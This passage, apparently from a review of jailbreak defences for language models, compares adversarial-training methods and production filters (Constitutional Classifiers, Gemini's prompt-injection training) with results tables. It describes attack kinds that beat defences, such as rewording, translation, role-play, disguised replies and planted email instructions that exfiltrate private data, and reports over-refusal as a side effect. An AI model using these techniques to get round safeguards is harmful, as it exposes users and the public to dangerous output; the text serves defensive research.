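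Because the bound depends on the singular values, Fu and Wang proposed a penalty that makes them more equal. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. However, Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in these runs, which could by itself explain the higher win rate. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. These experiments therefore do little to confirm the theory.

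### Rewording, translation and longer conversations

Some requests get past a trained model without any optimisation. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 refused commands, including harmless ones, but often complied when they phrased the same request politely. The standard training sets consist mostly of commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse anything phrased as a command. On politely worded harmful requests, R2D2 complied with 12.5%. Training with CAT reduced a Mistral model's compliance from 42.5% to 15.0%, and Zephyr's rate fell from 52.5% to zero. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic judge marked several harmful answers as safe.

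Models have the same weakness to requests reworded in the past tense (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024, cited by Hu and colleagues) and to translated requests, which Yong and colleagues used to jailbreak GPT-4 in 2023. These rewordings work on many models because they exploit gaps in the safety data rather than quirks of one network's weights.

Conversations cause a similar problem, because training usually uses single-request attacks, while a person can approach a harmful topic over several turns. Nathaniel Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that defences for language models did not yet withstand multi-turn attacks by people. X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models.

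### Training on prompts from a diffusion language model

Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to approximation error, which arises because the training set contains only a few of the prompts people might write. Continuous training reduces only optimisation error, which arises when the inner attack fails to find the worst perturbation of a given prompt.

To reduce the approximation error, they generate prompts backwards from harmful replies. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can keep the reply fixed and fill in a prompt that might have led to it. An ordinary language model cannot easily do this because it writes from left to right.

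They sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses from the target model, which gave 1,600 prompts in total. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these prompts, limiting the attack by its number of steps instead of a radius. The objective of this method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), is

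```
min over θ of   E over harmful replies y and sampled prompts x
                [ max over δ of  log p( y | x + δ ) − log p( refusal | x + δ ) ]
                + λ · KL( original model ‖ trained model ) on ordinary requests
```

The KL term measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved from the original's.

A theorem supports the approach. If the loss always lies between −B and B, the average worst-case loss on sampled prompts differs from that on real prompts by at most 2Bτ, where τ is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. But Hu and colleagues assume τ is small and do not measure it, and at τ = 1 the bound allows any difference. The theorem also applies to the diffusion model's full distribution, not to the short, filtered list of prompts used in training.

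The filtering appears to matter. When Llama3-8B was trained on 16 prompts per behaviour that seldom worked on the target model, it resisted a test attack based on diffusion sampling on 39% of requests. Training on the 16 best prompts raised this to 78%, and even a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

### Results with and without the Inpainting attack

Hu and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. An attack succeeds on a request if at least one attempt produces a harmful reply. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of the request with randomly scrambled words, capitals and characters, while "Direct" samples 1,000 replies to the unaltered request. Inpainting uses prompts sampled from a diffusion model. Circuit breakers are a defence that redirects the internal representations behind harmful output. MixAT trains on both text and embedding attacks. The last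 column gives compliance on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| | Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| | Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
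| | MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| | Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None added | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| | Continuous | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| | MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

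DAT has by far the lowest success rate for any attack, at 36% on Llama3-8B compared with 88% for continuous training, and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B compared with 93%. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the Inpainting attack, which samples its prompts the same way as DAT's training data. Inpainting therefore tests DAT on new requests with a known attack, while the other defences have not seen the attack before.

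Leaving out Inpainting gives a fairer test of transfer. The exact share of requests on which at least one of GCG, PAIR and best-of-N succeeds is not available, but it must lie between the highest of their three success rates and the sum of all three.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| Latent | 15–24% | not tested |
| MixAT | 4–9% | 5–7% |
| DAT | 8–16% | 5–7% |

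On Llama3-8B, DAT has no clear advantage over continuous training against these attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, it is clearly better than continuous training but no better than MixAT. Latent training, which did so well in 2024, does no better than continuous training here. Circuit breakers have the lowest GCG success rate on Llama3-8B, at 3%, and do better against PAIR than continuous or latent training, but they fail against the random changes of best-of-N.

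Results from the version that trains on diffusion prompts without perturbing them support the distinction between the two errors. This version cut Inpainting's success rate from 98% to 23% but left best-of-N at 88%. Continuous training cut best-of-N from 99% to zero but left Inpainting at 88%. Robustness to one attack barely transferred to the other, and DAT resists both because it combines the two kinds of training. The combination had a small drawback, since Inpainting succeeded more often against DAT than against the version without perturbations.

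None of these tests used past-tense requests, translations or long conversations, even though failures on such inputs motivated the method. Diffusion prompts that worked on Llama3-8B also tended to work on other models, more so than GCG attacks did, so they may exploit the same weaknesses as natural rewordings. Only testing a DAT-trained model on such rewordings would show whether its robustness transfers to them.

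### Over-refusal

All the methods that perturb embeddings or activations made the models refuse more harmless requests. On Llama3-8B, XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to around 45% with continuous training, latent training, MixAT and DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the model trained with DAT complied less often than the one trained with continuous training, so part of its robustness may come from refusing more. The circuit-breaker model maintained its compliance, but its developers used XSTest in training, so its score is not comparable with the others.

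Knowledge tests mostly fail to detect this drawback. DAT left Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, almost unchanged at 63.9%. R2D2 scored slightly higher than Zephyr on MMLU but answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, such as requests for a story. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that researchers usually run such tests without the conversation format, and a safety-trained model may refuse only when that format is present. When they added it to 5,700 MMLU questions, R2D2 refused 308 and a Zephyr model with continuous training refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

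Developers can trade some robustness for fewer refusals by giving the ordinary requests more weight. Hu and colleagues varied this weight and the number of attack steps on Llama3-8B. At the same XSTest compliance, DAT resisted Inpainting better than continuous training and MixAT. When DAT complied about as often as the original model, it was still about as robust to Inpainting as the earlier methods. They did not plot this trade-off for GCG, PAIR or best-of-N.

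## Widening the range of jailbreaks used in training

Distributional adversarial training combined sampled prompts with embedding perturbations because each protected against attacks that the other missed. An obvious next step is to train on as many kinds of jailbreak as possible. Any resulting gain can be attributed to variety only if three other explanations don't fully account for it: a more varied training set often has more examples, it is more likely to contain something close to the test attack, and the model may simply refuse more requests.

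### Tactics mined from chat logs

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, made an early large-scale attempt to widen this range. They took about 17,000 harmful prompts written by ordinary users from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to separate the request in each prompt from the tactics used to disguise it, starting from 35 tactics they had found by hand. Merging similar tactics left 5,688 groups. Samples of 500 prompts from three older safety datasets each contained only 66 to 84 groups.

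A language model makes training prompts by rewriting plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each. Filters then remove rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples and includes both harmful and harmless prompts, in plain and jailbreak styles. The harmless jailbreak-style prompts apply the same tactics to acceptable requests.

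Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on general instructions plus different parts of this data. The first three columns of figures in the table are attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. The DAN jailbreaks come from another source.

| Safety data added | Plain requests | DAN | New WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
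|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Plain and jailbreaks, harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
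| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The new WildJailbreak attacks come from the same procedure as the training prompts, so success rates near 1% show only that the model resists new examples of a familiar kind. DAN tests transfer better. Training on harmful jailbreaks alone lowered DAN's success rate from 66.0% to 44.3%, no better than training on plain requests. The model apparently learned to refuse anything in the style of WildJailbreak, since it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in that style.

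Adding those harmless prompts to the training data cut DAN's success rate to 16.0%. To answer some disguised requests and refuse others, the model had to attend to the request itself, and this carried over to DAN's disguises. A general rise in refusals cannot explain the improvement, because refusals of harmless prompts fell sharply at the same time. The number of examples probably doesn't explain it either. If each type contributed 50,000 examples, as in the full mixture, three of the combinations had 100,000 each, yet their DAN success rates were 16.0%, 36.7% and 43.7%.

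It is harder to rule out that WildJailbreak helped because its training data resembled the test attacks. Users share DAN-style templates widely, so the chat logs used to build WildJailbreak probably contained many of them. However, the older public datasets included actual DAN prompts, and the model trained on them still did worse on DAN than the model trained on all of WildJailbreak.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Just 2,000 safety examples made a large difference, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. Each added jailbreak has its own random selection of tactics, so this experiment increases quantity and variety together.

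These comparisons use one base model, except for a 13-billion-parameter version on which DAN's success rate was 10.7%. Small differences may not hold on another model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 91 attack templates on small models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. The same template worked best against both models in only 27% of pairs.

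### New jailbreaks as combinations of old techniques

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones. If so, a model trained on composed prompts that cover enough combinations of the old techniques should resist many attacks that nobody has yet published.

To test this, they analysed 32 papers on jailbreaks published over two years. An automated procedure extracted the techniques from the attacks and compressed them into a dictionary of basic ones, removing the overlap between near-duplicates. Dictionary learning in general represents each item as a list of numbers z and looks for a set of entries D from which it can rebuild every item:

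```
min over D and a of   sum over items i of   ‖ zᵢ − D·aᵢ ‖² + λ·‖aᵢ‖₁
```

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second pushes most of the weights in aᵢ to zero, so that each item uses only a few entries. A language model then writes a readable description of each entry.

The researchers split the attacks by date, built the dictionary from the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The later techniques were largely combinations of a few earlier entries, and the reconstructions improved steadily as the dictionary covered more techniques.

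Dabas and colleagues apply several dictionary entries to the same harmful request and train the model on many such combinations. They report that this substantially improves resistance to the later attacks, including those spread over several turns of conversation, while over-refusal stays low. They also compare covering more techniques with adding more data, and conclude that coverage matters beyond the number of examples. WildJailbreak's data experiment could not separate the effect of coverage from that of the amount of data.

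A split by date is more realistic than a random one because it keeps variants of future attacks out of the training set. The later attacks may still resemble earlier ones, since researchers often build on published work. An attacker who knew the dictionary could also look for a technique outside it.

The reconstructions are weaker evidence for the defence than the training results. A language model may describe an unfamiliar technique in familiar terms, making it look more like older techniques than it is. Even an attack that really does recombine old techniques can defeat a defended model. In Go, nearly all the attackers that beat the defended programs used new versions of the ring that those programs had trained against.

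### Embedding perturbations around reworded requests

*MixAT* widens training in a different way, by combining rewording with embedding perturbations. If R(x) is the request x reworded with one of 40 persuasion strategies, the paper compares four kinds of training input:

```
rewording training      R(x)
continuous training     x + δ,   with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
DualAT                  R(x) in some batches, x + δ in the others
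MixAT                   R(x) + δ in some batches, x + δ in the others
```

MixAT can perturb a request that has already been disguised by rewording, so training covers inputs that neither rewording nor perturbation would produce alone. By default, half the batches use reworded requests.

The main measure in *MixAT* is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeds. The seven are the plain request, persuasive rewording, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. Default MixAT training includes only the first two. The last row of the table shows a version in which a tenth of the training samples also use GCG.

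| Training | Zephyr, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama3, 8 billion | Llama3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Continuous | 67.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewording | 77.5% | 100.0% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 52.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
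| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | not tested | 15.0% | not tested | 5.0% | not tested |

MixAT does far better than either of its components on every model. On every model except Mistral, no plain or reworded request succeeded against it, so all the failures came from attacks absent from training.

Zephyr and Mistral differ by fifteen requests despite being the same size, while the two sizes of Qwen2.5 differ by three, so the choice of model mattered much more here than the difference in size.

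The measure also depends on which attacks it includes, since a MixAT-trained Llama3-8B did far worse when Hu and colleagues included Inpainting in their own tests.

Experiments on Zephyr with a shorter training schedule help separate the effect of jailbreak variety from that of quantity. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

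| Training | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one of seven | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Continuous | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| Rewording | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT, half reworded | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT, half reworded | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
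| MixAT, all reworded | 0.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 93.6% |

Training on rewordings does little against GCG, while continuous training leaves the model open to persuasion. Combining the two fixes most of these weaknesses without more training examples. Some of the improvement over continuous training comes from training on persuasive rewording, which is also one of the seven test attacks. But TAP, which neither method trained on, succeeded on 30.0% of requests after continuous training alone, so the improvement does not come only from the overlap between training and test attacks.

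Mixing the attacks across batches (DualAT) was less reliable than combining them in one input (MixAT). As the share of reworded batches varied from 10% to 90%, the measure ranged from 15.0% to 72.5% for DualAT and from 5.0% to 22.5% for MixAT.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that robustness need not come from refusing more. The model answered almost as many harmless prompts as the original, yet only 12.5% of harmful requests succeeded under any of the attacks. That result comes from a single run, though, and XSTest compliance varied widely across three runs of default MixAT training (62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%). Default MixAT also made larger models refuse much more, with compliance falling from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama3-8B and from about 99% to between 40% and 48% on both Qwen2.5 models.

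Several other results are consistent with the idea that adversarial training protects better against attacks similar to those used in training. MixAT trains on persuasive rewordings, which resemble PAIR and TAP attacks, and its largest gains over continuous training are against those two. GCG is less similar, and on Llama3-8B it succeeded more often against MixAT (22.5%) than against continuous training (7.5%). When GCG was added to MixAT's training data, GCG's success rate fell to 2.5%, but PAIR's rose from 2.5% to 7.5%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT and never against continuous or latent training.

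Variety cannot make up for weak attacks. When the researchers generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, at least one attack succeeded on 25.0% of requests for Zephyr and 55.0% for Llama3-8B. With the default method, which used the same two types of attack but generated them against the model as it changed during training, the figures were 15.0% and 25.0%.

Attack success rates varied considerably between repeated runs, but the gap between MixAT and continuous training is much larger than this variation. Three runs of the attacks on one continuously trained Zephyr model had success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while the rates for MixAT were between 12.5% and 17.5%. On a larger set of 240 requests, tested without GCG or human-written jailbreaks, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests with continuous training and 6.7% with MixAT.

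### A defence that needs only plain requests

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, got nearly the same protection from training with no jailbreaks at all. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. It multiplies the output of a head by a single factor:

```
factor = exp[ log 5 · tanh( q·w/√d + b ) ]
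```

The list q is the head's query for the current token, d is the length of q, and w and b are learned in training. The factor lies between 1/5 and 5, so the defence can weaken or strengthen a head without changing the direction of its output. Training also selects which fifth of the heads to adjust. The adjustment applies only while the model processes the prompt.

The main experiment's training data pairs 15 harmful requests with refusals and 15 ordinary requests with the model's usual answers. The table averages results over five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The nine test attacks are plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR and six methods that optimise token strings, including GCG. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refuse.

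| Harmful training examples | All nine attacks rejected | Human-written rejected | PAIR rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG | 97.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 96.6% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 10.1% |
| 20 of each | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

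With 15 harmful examples, training on a mixture of three families of prompt gave no real advantage over training on plain requests alone. Models trained on the mixture did worse against human-written jailbreaks than models trained on plain requests, even though a third of the mixture's examples were human-written. Most of that shortfall came from two of the five models. Quadrupling the number of examples helped more than going from one family to three.

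The PAIR results again suggest that protection depends on how similar the training attacks are to the test attack. None of the models was trained on PAIR prompts, but these are fluent text like the human-written jailbreaks, and training on human-written jailbreaks gave the best protection against PAIR at this data size. A varied set with only a few examples of the most relevant type may protect less well than a narrow set of that type.

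These results seem to conflict with WildJailbreak, where training on plain requests left DAN with a success rate of over 40%. The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues began with a base model and removed refusals from its instruction data, so the model had to learn from scratch what to refuse. The chat models already rejected 71.2% of attacks, and AttentionSwitch trains on refusals like the ones they gave. It may mainly strengthen their tendency to refuse, and almost any harmful request would be enough for that. Similarly, in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training without perturbations produced most of the reduction in attack success on Llama-3-8B.

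Obidov and colleagues ran adaptive attacks separately from this comparison. The undefended models have identical GCG and PAIR scores in the main and adaptive tests, which suggests that the main tests reused attacks made against the undefended models. The adaptive tests ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. In these tests, the version trained only on plain requests rejected 88.9% of GCG attacks, down from 95.6% in the main tests, and 81.5% of PAIR attacks, down from 93.8%. It averaged 85.2% across the two attacks, still well above the undefended models' 59.2%.

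Obidov and colleagues did not test the version trained on three families in this way. The near tie between 96.4% and 96.6% therefore shows only that variety adds little against jailbreaks prepared for another model. Variety might matter more against an attacker who searches for whatever the defence missed. Both scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference.

Most of the over-refusal rate of about 10% was present without the defence, since the undefended models already refused 8.6% of these prompts. The defence added about 1.4 percentage points, or three or four of the 250 prompts per model. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks, nearly as many as AttentionSwitch, but it gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests. It rejected so many attacks because it refused almost everything, which the rejection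 rate alone would not have shown.

XSTest may still miss some of the over-refusal that AttentionSwitch causes. Its prompts are mostly short questions that sound dangerous, such as one about shooting a goal in football. The WildJailbreak model trained on harmful jailbreaks alone refused only 7.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, fewer than before the safety training. But it refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style. Obidov and colleagues did not test harmless prompts written in that style.

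### Variety at a fixed number of examples

Other recent experiments suggest that extra training examples often add little unless they cover new failures. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2026 paper on models that use only part of their network for each token, training on a quarter to a half of the available jailbreaks usually worked about as well as training on all of them.

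*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the harmful responses used in training instead of the attacks. Fine-tuning a model to avoid its own harmful responses reduced jailbreak success from 75% to 36% with ordinary sampling, and to 24% with responses selected for diversity. Both methods appear to have used 64 samples, so quantity is unlikely to explain the difference. A third sampling method reduced jailbreak success only to 41%.

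Memorising the test requests does not seem to explain much either. *SoK* describes an experiment that fine-tuned older models to simulate exposure to benchmark data. Attack success fell by an average of 27.9% on HarmBench and 26.1% on a new dataset. This shows that the protection transferred to new requests, which is easier than transferring to new kinds of attack.

A classifier trained on a large but narrow dataset can do poorly at detecting other kinds of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on about 85,000 labelled conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including jailbreaks and deception about the use of software tools. The classifiers caught 39% of these failures on average. Adding detectors for unfamiliar text raised this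 to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

Developers who want more varied attacks cannot rely on an automated attacker to supply them. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model together, rewarding the attacker only for success. Across three runs, the attacker's typical success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%. Its attacks on the same request also became more alike, as the average distance between their embeddings fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. Each run had produced 36,864 training attacks by then.

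Rewarding the attacker for variety may help. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models* (2024) trained an attacker to sample many different successful prompts instead of converging on a few. Models trained on those prompts also resisted other automated attackers, although those attackers had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

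## Production safeguards tested by attackers with new methods

Automated attackers tend to settle on a few kinds of attack, so some developers also pay people to look for new ones. Anthropic has published the results of such tests for the filters that guard its Claude models. Google DeepMind relied mainly on attack programs, which it reruns on each new version of its Gemini models. Both developers trained on known attacks, then tested the defence against attackers who could adapt to it.

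### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guard a chat model with two filters, both language models fine-tuned to classify text. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply as the chat model writes it and cuts it off if a score passes a threshold. Unlike adversarial training of the chat model, this method leaves the chat model's weights unchanged. But the filters do learn from attacked inputs, so it still matters whether their robustness transfers to new attacks.

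Sharma and colleagues turned to filters partly because fine-tuning the chat model on successful attacks had not reliably generalised in early experiments, for example from ordinary text to code. Training a filter starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. The training data come from four steps:

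- A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
- Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine such changes.
- For some versions of the filters, a language model also receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks based on them.
- The developers add ordinary harmless requests.

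Training on data about permitted topics made the filters much more robust at the same rate of false alarms. A filter that distinguishes poorly between permitted and forbidden topics needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets more attacks through. Including more kinds of rewriting in the training data generally helped too.

Sharma and colleagues also trained filters of five sizes on the same amount of data. Larger filters caught more attacks, and for the prompt filter, the gap between familiar and held-out attacks shrank as size increased. Howe and colleagues similarly found that larger classifiers performed better when the attack string moved slightly.

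### An automated test with held-out attacks

The version meant for practical use blocks information about chemical weapons. To test it, Sharma and colleagues generated jailbreak attempts for ten forbidden questions by combining published techniques, techniques found by Anthropic staff and text transformations. Of these, 5,681 used techniques and transformations that were not in the training data. An attempt succeeded if the reply covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's replies, including at least two harmful ones.

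The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The filters affected chemistry questions more, blocking an extra 3.4% of ordinary chemistry requests and 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

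The test attacks were only partly unseen. Sharma and colleagues chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible within limits on false alarms. The announcement also describes a test of 10,000 prompts, so the 4.4% may include techniques used in training. The held-out techniques were new mainly to the prompt filter. The reply filter did better on them, perhaps because some of them made the chat model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

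### The red-teaming programme and the public challenge

Anthropic had earlier invited 405 red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to test a prototype. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. In this test, the jailbreak had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

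None of the 113 reports met this standard, though nine contained answers to more than six questions. One seemed to contain answers to all ten, but only because a bug let text through after the filter had flagged it. Many of the best reports scored well because attackers exploited the automated grading, either with long replies or by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report had more than five.

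The robust prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week's access to a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. For five days, nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions. Then four participants did, one using a universal jailbreak and another using a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

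The attackers succeeded with familiar types of attack, such as disguised text and role-play. The published instructions for the chemical-weapons prompt filter already mention both. As in Go, attackers exploited new versions of a weakness that the defence had been trained against.

The practical filters may have been easier to break because they refused fewer requests, but the two tests also differed in other ways. Challenge participants could check their answers with an automated grader, which someone trying to build a weapon would not have. Most red teamers in the earlier programme got only one retry after feedback. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the challenge, but in normal use it could update them after discovering an attack.

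The automated test was misleading about universal jailbreaks. No single transformation in it got the model to answer all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters also protected against universal attacks, but people then found a universal jailbreak within a week. A fixed test measures how often the listed attacks succeed, while an attacker who can keep adapting needs only one that works.

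### A filter that checks requests and replies together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing uncovered two kinds of attack that beat the 2025 design. One hid the harmful request from the prompt filter. The other disguised the reply, whose meaning was unclear to the reply filter because it did not have access to the request. Such attacks also make the chat model less capable. Two of them lowered its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

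Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with the request. Their final system first applies a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute to calculate a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores.

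The table compares four systems in paid red-teaming. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
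| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Between campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards and put the filters on different chat models.

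Finding no universal jailbreak in such a programme is also weak evidence that none exists. The programme found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours of red-teaming but not the number of people involved.

The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point figure from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture.

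Cunningham and colleagues still used fixed tests during development. They compared probes on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used in training, then used results on the same exchanges to choose how to weight the probe and the filter. They warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of test cases.

### Filters against cyberattacks

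Anthropic's newer models also have filters for hacking requests. When the filters detect one sent to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, an older, less capable model answers instead, according to Fable 5's system card. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty programme for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found none.

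Disputes soon arose over what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also pointed out that getting past the chat model's refusals does not disable the separate filters. That month, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to the model over a bypass that Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted by Willison, 2026).

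In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The filters still blocked some harmless requests, but fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. A jailbreak must do a lot to count as "universal" or "critical", so a system can have neither kind and still fail against someone who needs help with only one task.

### Fine-tuning Gemini on planted instructions

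Google DeepMind changed the chat model itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which someone plants instructions in material that the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. The user's request is harmless, but the planted text is meant to make the model send private data to the attacker. The attacker cannot see the data or the conversation, so the same text has to work for many users.

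The attackers in these tests were programs. TAP and a similar method called Actor-Critic write fluent text, while Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction. Shi and colleagues used all three to attack an earlier model in many simulated conversations. They then used a fourth method to turn the successful attacks into thousands of variations. To get correct responses for training, they added a warning about private data to the model's prompt and kept the responses that followed the user's request and ignored the planted text. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples with supervised fine-tuning and also used reinforcement learning.

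The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar, which was reserved for testing. The conversations and private data used in testing were also new. But the same three programs produced the attacks for both training and testing, so the results do not show whether robustness transfers to attacks from a new kind of program.

The programs searched for new attacks against each model. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of test conversations in which a program's best planted text made the model send out a passport number.

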